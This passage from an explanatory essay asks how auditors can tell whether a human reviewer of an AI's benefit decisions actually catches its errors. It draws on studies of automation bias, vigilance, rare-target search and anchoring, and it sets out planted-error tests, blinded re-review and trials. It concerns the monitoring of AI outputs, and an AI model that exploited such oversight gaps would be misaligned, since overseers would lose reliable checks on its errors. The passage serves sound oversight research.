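*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave.

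In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on these scans with the AI (0.44, down from 0.47). Such a small change probably doesn't explain all the missed cancers, so some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it.

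The same readers handled the AI's false alarms better. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy scan on which six of the ten readers, working alone, marked something suspicious. When the AI put three false marks on it, only two did. Readers can check and dismiss a false mark, but when the AI misses a cancer there is no mark to check. The benefits agency's clerk may likewise be good at checking a stated reason for refusal and poor at noticing what the software left out, so an auditor should test both.

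People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it doesn't contradict the finding about missed cancers.

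### Fading attention and rare errors

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. If the clerk's attention fades in the same way, the clerk will catch fewer errors as a session goes on and more again after a break. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments use signals that soon vanish, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A benefit claim also stays on the screen, so a distracted clerk has a chance to look again.

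Rare errors are hard to find even for a rested reviewer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial images of baggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

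People who expect to find nothing tend to stop searching sooner and are more likely to look straight at a rare target without recognising it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they respond before they have finished looking.

As a result, a reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors when the AI improves. Suppose the agency's software improves until only 30 recommendations a month are wrong instead of 300, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 50% to 30% because errors are so much rarer. Claimants are much better off, since 21 errors get through instead of 150, but the clerk now stops only nine errors a month instead of 150. Wolfe's percentages may not apply to benefit claims, though, because searching a bag for a weapon is a visual task, while checking a claim for a wrong income is mostly reading.

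Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering explained most of the extra misses when the T was rare, although the researchers still think that rarity has some effect of its own.

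When no T was present, people who were rarely shown one said so more quickly, while people whose minds had wandered took longer. An auditor therefore can't assume that a slow approval was a careful one.

### The first answer

Seeing an answer first can bias a reviewer's own estimate towards it, even when the reviewer suspects a mistake. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Suppose the agency's software calculates that a claimant must repay $900 when the right figure is $400. A clerk with strong automation bias accepts the $900. A clerk who anchors on it might think it is too high but lower it only to $700. An auditor who only counts overrides would record this as a success, even though the agency still takes $300 too much.

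Reviewers can anchor on their own first answers too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their initial impressions. Changing whether the clerk or the AI answers first may therefore replace one kind of mistake with another.

### An AI for heart sounds that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether physicians notice when an AI fails. The 48 participants, over a third of whom were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but in the experiment it was right for 90% of the first ten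 sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as a further clue that something was wrong.

The 48 physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed.

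Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. Answering first did not help overall, and in the last block these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers had not become less accurate, so they were abandoning correct answers because of the AI's. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the result is stronger evidence that answering first did not help than that it does harm.

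The physicians' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Real malfunctions are usually less extreme than an AI that is wrong every time, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more evidence than a recording provides. But busy doctors have less time to think about whether the software is working.

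These physicians made the results worse when the AI worked well and better when it failed. In the first block, the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, more often than the physicians using it. In the last block, the AI alone would have been wrong every time, and the physicians corrected 58% of the cases. An auditor who tested reviewers only while the AI worked well would miss their value when it fails.

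The physicians' decisions also revealed the fault better than their answers to the researchers did. There were only two possible classifications and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there was an override. The physicians overrode 58% of its outputs in that block, up from between 9% and 29% in the first, judging by the accuracy figures. A hospital that tracked overrides could have seen the increase even though most of its doctors had noticed nothing. Gaube and colleagues call monitoring across many cases *systemic oversight* and recommend it alongside the review of single outputs.

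### Telling inability from indifference

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the benefits agency's records.

| Cause of the missed errors | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The clerk opens the file and works on it, but finds fewer errors than when deciding similar claims without the AI. |
| Fading attention | Catches fall during a session and recover after a break. Some of the wrong approvals took a long time. |
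| Rare errors | The clerk catches familiar kinds of error and misses unusual ones. Approvals get quicker as errors get rarer. |
| Anchoring | Corrected amounts lie between the AI's figure and the right one. |
| Indifference | Files stay closed, and the clerk misses obvious errors about as often as subtle ones at any time of day. |

These patterns can overlap, and some have innocent explanations. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment read faster as the session went on, but practice, fatigue or growing trust could each explain that.

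The auditor can separate the causes further by giving the clerk two similar batches of old claims, one with the AI's recommendations and one without, and saying that both are tests. If the clerk finds 70% of the errors in the batch without recommendations and 30% in the batch with them, the recommendations are causing the clerk to miss errors. If the figure is 30% for both, either the clerk lacks the skill or the files don't contain the evidence, and reducing automation bias would change little.

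The auditor could also offer a bonus for each error found. If a clerk's catch rate then rises from 30% to 70%, the clerk was able to do better. But that doesn't prove the clerk was indifferent, because *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward also reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. Someone may also be able to concentrate intensely for an hour to earn a bonus, but not for a month.

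Auditors can also learn from the reasons reviewers give for changing their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiologists in training revised their ratings. Some had looked again at a finding the AI pointed out, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. Trust in the AI was the main reason when their confidence changed but their rating didn't. An auditor should worry more about changes based on trust, since they don't involve looking at the evidence again.

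### Judging first and reading explanations

A simple remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to do this. The practice is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people before they agree automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective versions tend to annoy people. Busy staff may therefore look for ways around them.

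Cognitive forcing has also failed outside the heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. An agency that adopts the method therefore needs to test it on its own staff.

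Auditors get better data when reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring automation bias by how often a wrong AI output leads reviewers to abandon a correct first judgment. An auditor can calculate this only if the software stores the reviewer's first answer.

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. At the agency, a link to the exact line of the payslip might help, but a page of fluent reasoning might take longer to check than the claim itself.

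The format of the AI's output also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did no better overall than the unaided group, and when the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it 63% to 80% of the time.

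Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's mistakes, but their figures on wrong diagnoses are less clear. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the diagnosis without any real explanation. The reasoning may have helped more by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses. In both groups, though, the radiologists rejected roughly 70% of the wrong diagnoses, far more than one would expect from the mammography figures.

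Another approach is to hide the AI's answer and ask the reviewer to answer only part of the question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw AI suggestions on difficult questions adopted 77% of the right ones and 61% of the wrong ones. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not overrely on it in the same way. The agency could ask its clerk "What income does this payslip show?" and have the software compare the clerk's answer with its own.

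### Training, planted errors and second readers

Experience protects reviewers in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes flagged bulging blood vessels that weren't there. In cases with these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI. But in the mammography experiment, even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

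A quick warning is a poor substitute for experience, which takes years to acquire. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Training in how AI fails may work better, but there is little evidence for this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says only that AI support may bring larger benefits when doctors also receive such training.

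Making errors appear more often has worked better in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays, many or all of them with a T, and told the students afterwards whether one had been there, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the added displays. If the agency plants only misread payslips, its clerks may get better at catching those without getting better at spotting a wrong household size.

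An AI whose reliability changes by itself won't have the same effect, since most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice when their AI's reliability collapsed. Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that didn't solve the problem of people missing rare targets. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate it, which supports the doubts about minimum review times for search warrants. Filming the searchers improved their overall performance but left them just as prone to miss rare targets.

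A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different errors, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues about doctors and AI. Suppose two clerks each catch half of the agency's wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If both miss the same errors because the AI's summary hides them, they still catch only 50%, and the agency pays two salaries. Showing the second clerk the file without the summary should make their misses overlap less.

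### What managers do with the result

Automation bias alone doesn't show that someone designed a review step to assign blame. Dratsch and colleagues had no reason to shift blame onto radiologists, but the radiologists in their study still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how much the managers' response adds to the evidence. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that the clerk's post exists mainly to place blame, and that 80% of such posts have a low catch rate, compared with 60% of posts created to catch errors. Finding a low catch rate then raises the probability of a blame purpose only from 50% to 57%. If managers then learn of the result and change nothing for six months, and this happens with 90% of the blame posts but only 30% of the others, the probability rises to 80%. Whatever the real percentages are, a low catch rate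 is weak evidence of a blame purpose if posts created to catch errors often have one too.

This inference works only if managers know how well their own clerks catch errors. An untested clerk may be catching plenty of them, so Neely (2026) goes too far in writing, in *A human in the loop is not a control*, that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature". A director who has read about the mammography experiment has good reason to test the clerk, but doesn't yet know the clerk's catch rate. Refusing to run that test is suspicious, though less so than ignoring a bad result.

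The remedies often fail, so the auditor also shouldn't expect managers to succeed at once. A director is clearly trying to reduce errors if she has caseworkers judge disability claims before seeing the AI's recommendation, finds that this doesn't help, and then stops showing them the recommendation at all. So is a director who can't afford a repair but stops telling the public that a human checks every decision for accuracy.

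A director who leaves the step unchanged might still have a good defence. The clerk may catch few errors in a normal month but, like the physicians in the last block, correct many cases if the software breaks down. The auditor can check whether the director relies on the clerk for this by asking who would notice a sudden rise in overrides, and whether that person has the authority to switch the software off.

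## How can an auditor measure what a reviewer catches?

There are several ways to test the clerk, so a director who has never done it can't claim that no test exists. An auditor can plant known errors in the clerk's queue, or have a caseworker re-decide some of the claims the clerk has reviewed. If the software has ever malfunctioned, the auditor can check what the clerk did with the bad output. The agency can also run a trial in which some claims skip the clerk or go to a different reviewer.

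A checklist is much easier to use than any of these tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. An auditor can quickly confirm that the clerk has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button, but the clerk may still miss most errors. Testing what the clerk catches takes time and people who know how to run experiments, and the agency may have to repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

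Without a test, planners have to guess the catch rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. A mix of AI-guided and ordinary review brings 24 jurisdictions to the error target if reviewers correct 60% of those errors, and 27 if they correct all of them. The simulation doesn't include a rate as low as 5%, which is the rate for a clerk who stops 15 of 300 errors.

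### Planting errors in the queue

At the benefits agency, the test could run like this:

1. Choose closed claims whose right answer the agency knows, and attach a wrong recommendation to each. The AI's own past mistakes are the best material.
2. Ask a few experienced caseworkers to confirm that a careful reader could find each error in the file.
3. Prepare an equal number of similar claims with correct recommendations.
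4. Mix both kinds into the ordinary queue at random, on the usual screen.
5. Intercept the clerk's decisions before they reach the payment system.
6. Count a catch only if the clerk rejects or corrects the recommendation for the right reason.

Ghanem also recommends including matched items without flaws, because otherwise a clerk who rejects 80% of all items would score as well as one who finds 80% of the errors.

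With 200 planted errors, the careful clerk from the earlier example catches about 160 and the random clerk about six. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true catch rates that fit the result, is 74% to 85% for the careful clerk and 1% to 6% for the random one. In a smaller test, a clerk who catches 16 of 20 errors also scores 80%, but the interval is much wider, from 58% to 92%.

If a clerk catches none of *n* planted errors, the true catch rate is probably below about 3/*n*. A clerk with catch rate *c* misses all *n* with probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *c* reaches 3/*n*. So a clerk who catches none of 20 errors could still have a catch rate of up to about 15%, while one who catches none of 200 probably has a rate below 1.5%. Likewise, a clerk who catches all 200 probably misses fewer than 1.5% of errors like these.

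### Threat Image Projection at airports

Many airports plant errors in real work every day. Their software, called Threat Image Projection (TIP), inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the security screener reports the threat, then gives the screener feedback. Like the clerk, screeners look for something that rarely appears, though they aren't checking an AI's recommendation.

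The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version kept in British law, lets airports use threat image projection (TIP) as on-the-job training if the image library holds at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles. Employers must also evaluate each screener every six months, share the result with the screener and use it to plan training. Britain still approves particular libraries, and the list in the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) was updated in March 2025.

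In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

The 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images, and 34% of the images were judged unrealistic in some way. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These flaws affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags. However, the raters judged only 14% of the images to look artificial in general. They had also just spent an hour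 learning what to look for, so a busy screener may notice fewer of the flaws.

Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider TIP useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on it also do better on a certification test. The benefits agency should likewise rely on its planted errors more to rank clerks than to estimate how many of the AI's own mistakes the clerks catch.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

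The auditor chooses how hard the planted errors are to spot, and that choice can determine the catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. An agency that wants a high catch rate can plant $5,000 mistakes in claims where the AI usually errs by $50. To prevent this, the auditor should plant errors of the same sizes and kinds as those found in appeals and re-reviews.

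The auditor's test should include missing information as well as wrong information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. Nobody knows how closely this mix resembles the errors in real papers, so the 71% catch rate may not hold there. An auditor who tested the agency's clerks only with misread payslips would learn little about whether they notice a second income that the AI left out. Ghanem advises reporting results separately for each kind of error and repeating the measurement whenever the model changes.

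Planting errors can also make clerks more alert, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. If the agency plants 200 errors in one month, the share of wrong recommendations in the queue rises from 3% to about 5%. Spreading them over four months keeps the share at about 3.5%. The auditor can also check whether the clerk rejects more of the ordinary claims once the test begins. Extra alertness is welcome, and airports use TIP partly to produce it. But the measured catch rate then applies to a clerk who expects planted errors, so the agency has to keep planting them to keep the figure accurate.

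Clerks may also recognise the planted claims. Some screeners recognise TIP images because they look artificial, although the nine whom Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed said that no noise or delay gave them away. An old form, an odd case number or a date that falls on a Sunday could reveal a planted benefit claim. After the test, the auditor can show the clerks a mixed list of claims and ask which ones were planted. If they do much better than chance, the catch rate is too high to trust. The test display also has to match the one clerks use in ordinary work. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which both the information people received beforehand and the design of what they saw during the task affected how well they detected errors.

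A planted error could harm real people if it slipped out of the test, so the agency should never alter a live claim, and should check each day that no planted claim has reached the payment system. The test will also make real claimants wait longer, a smaller harm that the agency can't avoid. If each recommendation takes ten minutes to read, 200 wrong ones and 200 correct ones take about 67 hours of clerks' time.

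Clerks also deserve to know that the agency plants errors, though not which ones. *Human review*, by Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests a similar exercise it calls "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

### Having someone decide the claims again

The blinded re-review that gives the AI's error rate can also measure the clerk's catch rate if the auditor draws one random sample from the clerk's approvals and another from the clerk's rejections. This method uses the AI's real mistakes instead of artificial ones. If the caseworker and the clerk disagree about a claim, a second caseworker decides without knowing who gave which answer.

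Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 approvals from each clerk. About six of the careful clerk's approvals are wrong (0.6%, confidence interval 0.3% to 1.3%), compared with about 30 of the random clerk's (3.0%, confidence interval 2.1% to 4.3%). The random clerk's approval adds no information, because 3% of the AI's recommendations were already wrong before review.

Checking rejections separates the two clerks even more clearly, and takes far fewer files. Of every 100 rejections, about 83 are sound for the careful clerk, compared with three for the random clerk. An auditor who has only a week of a caseworker's time should probably use some of it to check rejections.

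The two samples together give the catch rate:

*catch rate = sound rejections ÷ (sound rejections + wrong approvals)*

The careful clerk rejected about 289 recommendations that month, and 83% of those rejections, or 240, were correct. The clerk also approved about 9,711 recommendations, of which 0.6%, or 58, were wrong. The clerk therefore caught 240 of 298 errors, a catch rate of about 80%. Because the sample contained only six wrong approvals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. It would be a good sign if the clerk had caught a similar share of the planted errors. If the clerk had caught 80% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the planted errors would have been too easy to catch.

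The caseworker's own mistakes can distort the measurement. Wrongly faulting 1% of the careful clerk's sound approvals would add about ten false errors to the six real ones, nearly tripling the clerk's error count, so disputed claims need a second caseworker. Re-review also can't reveal an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income that neither the claimant nor an employer reported. And some questions have no agreed answer to check against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

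Re-review finds errors only after the agency has acted on them. The agency then knows of particular people it wrongly refused, and it should pay them.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

An auditor can use a malfunction to study how reviewers handle wrong outputs without having to invent any. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines one at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the call "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

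The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared calls for which the workers had seen similar scores. If the workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated such calls at the same rate whether or not the displayed score was right.

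Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have been labeled "mandatory" about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. In the 11 to 15 group, social workers accepted the family for services after more than half of the investigations into calls whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the investigations into other calls.

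The workers were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They did not investigate 43% of the calls labelled "mandatory" by mistake, but they also did not investigate 34% of all calls with that label, so much of their overriding had little to do with the fault. Some calls with a mistaken label may still have deserved an investigation, because the score was only one of the things a worker had to consider.

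This is good evidence that reviewers can correct a machine in real, high-stakes work, but weaker evidence that they noticed the fault. The workers heard the calls, could look up the county's records themselves, and had learned to do the job without a score. They may have judged the family's situation correctly without ever suspecting the score was wrong. That is enough for oversight meant to catch errors, since fewer of the tool's mistakes became decisions. But a benefits clerk who sees only the AI's summary, or who has never decided a claim by hand, may do much worse.

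The "correct" score was also only what the tool would have displayed if it had worked properly, which doesn't establish how much danger a child was in. The study therefore can't give a strict catch rate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar accident in Maryland, where human errors produced inconsistent sentencing recommendations. Judges were more likely to follow mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences and tended to discount mistakenly high ones. An auditor should therefore analyse errors in each direction separately.

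The benefits agency could use its own faulty software update in the same way. Once the vendor has repaired the software, the auditor reruns the affected month's claims, lists every recommendation that changes, and looks up what the clerk did at the time. If the update caused 300 extra errors, the careful clerk would have rejected about 240 of them and the random clerk about nine. Following individual claims is better than comparing monthly rejection rates because it doesn't require the clerk's behaviour to have stayed the same.

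The agency can do this only if it stored the claim data and the recommendation the clerk actually saw. The fault may also have produced unusually glaring errors or affected only one kind of claim. Someone also has to admit that the fault happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues say such faults are common but few organisations are open about them, and they praise the county for its openness.

### Removing or replacing the reviewer

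The software logs the AI's recommendation for each claim, so the agency already has a record of what would have happened without the clerk. In a re-review, an auditor can compare those recommendations with the final decisions without exempting any claims from review. A trial is useful when the clerk's presence may also deter mistakes before the review, or when the auditor wants to compare the clerk with a different safeguard.

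In a simple trial, the agency picks claims at random to go to the clerk and leaves the rest unreviewed. Caseworkers who don't know which claims were reviewed then judge the final decisions. To measure whether expecting a review makes staff more careful, the agency has to randomly assign whole offices instead and tell their staff whether anyone will check, because staff who don't know which claims will skip the clerk will take the same care with all of them.

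The trial needs far more claims when the reviewer has little effect. About 1.1% of final decisions are wrong with the careful clerk and 3.0% without a clerk. A trial with about 900 claims in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A clerk who catches 15 of 300 errors and introduces none lowers the share of wrong decisions only from 3.0% to 2.85%, and the trial would need about 200,000 claims in each group for the same chance of detecting that. Planting 200 errors would reveal this clerk's low catch rate much sooner. The clerk would catch about ten, which puts the catch rate between 3% and 9%.

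The trial may harm some people. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of what they studied would not be ethically feasible, because it would mean deliberately giving hotline workers wrong scores about children. The agency's trial wouldn't make its AI any worse, but about 27 wrong recommendations in a group of 900 would go uncorrected. The agency can reduce the harm by limiting the trial to simple renewals, or by holding every refusal until a caseworker has checked it. If the law requires a human decision, the agency can't remove the clerk, but it can send half of the claims to caseworkers who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

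The table assumes half an hour to prepare each planted error and ten minutes to decide a claim.

| Method | What it measures | Staff time at the agency | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The catch rate for errors the auditor has chosen | About 100 hours to prepare 200 errors, plus the clerk's time | The errors differ from the AI's real ones. |
| Blinded re-review | The catch rate and false rejection rate for the AI's real errors | About 183 hours per clerk for 1,000 approvals and 100 rejections | The caseworker's own mistakes look like the clerk's. |
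| Malfunction | How reviewers respond to real errors they didn't expect | Mostly data analysis, if the records exist | The fault produces untypical errors, and nobody can schedule one. |
| Trial | The difference the reviewer makes to final decisions, including deterrence if whole offices take part | About 300 hours to judge 1,800 claims | People whose claims skip review may come to harm. |

### Better judgment or more rejections?

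A clerk may catch more errors because they have become better at recognising them or because they have become more willing to reject outputs. Signal detection theory, developed by psychologists to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

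The theory imagines that every recommendation gives the clerk some feeling of suspicion. Wrong ones usually arouse more than correct ones, but the two overlap, and the clerk rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct recommendations arouse. The *criterion*, *c*, is where the clerk sets the threshold, and a lower value means more readiness to reject:

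*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The careful clerk catches 80% of errors and rejects 0.5% of correct recommendations, which gives a *d′* of 3.4. The random clerk rejects 3% of errors and 3% of correct recommendations, so *d′* is 0. *d′* would still be 0 if the random clerk rejected 80% of everything and so caught 160 of the 200 planted errors.

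Suppose newspapers criticize the agency and the careful clerk becomes nervous. The catch rate rises to 90%, but the false rejection rate rises to 1.6%. Sensitivity is still 3.4, so the clerk is no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. The agency now stops 270 errors a month instead of 240, but it also overturns about 155 correct recommendations instead of 49. Its wrong decisions rise from about 109 to 185. The change is an improvement only if missing an error does at least three and a half times as much harm as overturning a correct recommendation.

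In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how much each recommendation said about the checks behind it. The models together caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors. But as the recommendations described those checks in more detail, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. An auditor who had planted only errors would have rated that model nearly perfect. The models were always shown the evidence of each error, so the high catch rates don't show how well they would catch errors that are harder to find.

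If reviewers rate how much they agree with each output, an auditor can measure their judgment without relying on a single threshold. The experts in *EduPanel* gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct output 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The two clerks' results

| | Careful clerk | Random clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 200 | 160 (74% to 85%) | 6 (1% to 6%) |
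| Matched correct claims rejected, out of 200 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong approvals, out of 1,000 sampled | 6 (0.3% to 1.3%) | 30 (2.1% to 4.3%) |
| Sound rejections, out of 100 sampled | 83 (74% to 89%) | 3 (1% to 8%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 3.4 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions a month, compared with 300 without a clerk | About 109 | About 582 |

The careful clerk catches errors, and the random clerk makes the agency's decisions worse. The auditor can't tell from these results who is held responsible for the remaining errors, and needs the contracts, staff rules and complaint records to find out. If those records show that whoever signs a decision is responsible for it, the careful clerk's review both catches errors and assigns blame, while the random clerk's review only assigns blame and adds errors.

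The random clerk's results don't prove that the agency wanted a scapegoat. If the other clerks perform well with the same quota and screen, the agency probably has one bad employee. If they all do as badly, the auditor should look at what the managers control.

Whether a clerk deserves blame depends on what the clerk could have done. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reviewer with enough power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible. On this view, a clerk who had the file, the time and the authority but rejected claims at random deserves blame, while one who had 49 seconds per claim mostly doesn't.

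The table gives a verdict for each pattern an auditor is likely to find. The verdict "little or no effect" requires a test large enough to rule out a useful catch rate.

| Evidence about catching errors | Evidence about blame | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk catches many errors and rejects few correct recommendations. | The agency or the vendor answers for errors as before. | The review catches errors and doesn't shift blame. |
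| The clerk catches many errors and rejects few correct recommendations. | The clerk now answers for errors. | The review does both. It is fair to the clerk only if the clerk had the means to catch the errors that got through. |
| The review has little or no effect on harmful errors. | The clerk now answers for errors. Managers knew the result, could have acted, and changed nothing. | The review only places blame, and that is probably why it continues, unless the records show another reason. |
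| The review has little or no effect on harmful errors. | The clerk now answers for errors. Managers had never seen a test result. | The review only places blame. Whether anyone intended this: **cannot tell**. The auditor should report the result and return in six months. |
| The review has little or no effect on harmful errors. | Nobody's responsibility has changed. | The review does neither job, though it may serve another purpose, such as giving claimants a hearing. |
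| Final decisions contain more harmful errors than the AI's recommendations did. | Any | The review does harm, unless deterrence makes up for it. The agency should repair or stop it, whoever takes the blame. |
| The clerk catches most planted errors but few real ones. | Any | The planted errors were too easy or the clerk recognised them. The auditor should rely on the re-review. |
| The clerk caught one of ten planted errors, and nobody has re-reviewed any claims. | Any | **Cannot tell** whether the review catches errors. The true catch rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. |
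| The clerk catches many errors and rejects few correct recommendations. | The agency won't release its contracts or complaint records. | The review catches errors. Whether it also shifts blame: **cannot tell**. |

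## What do regulators and courts accept as proof of real review?

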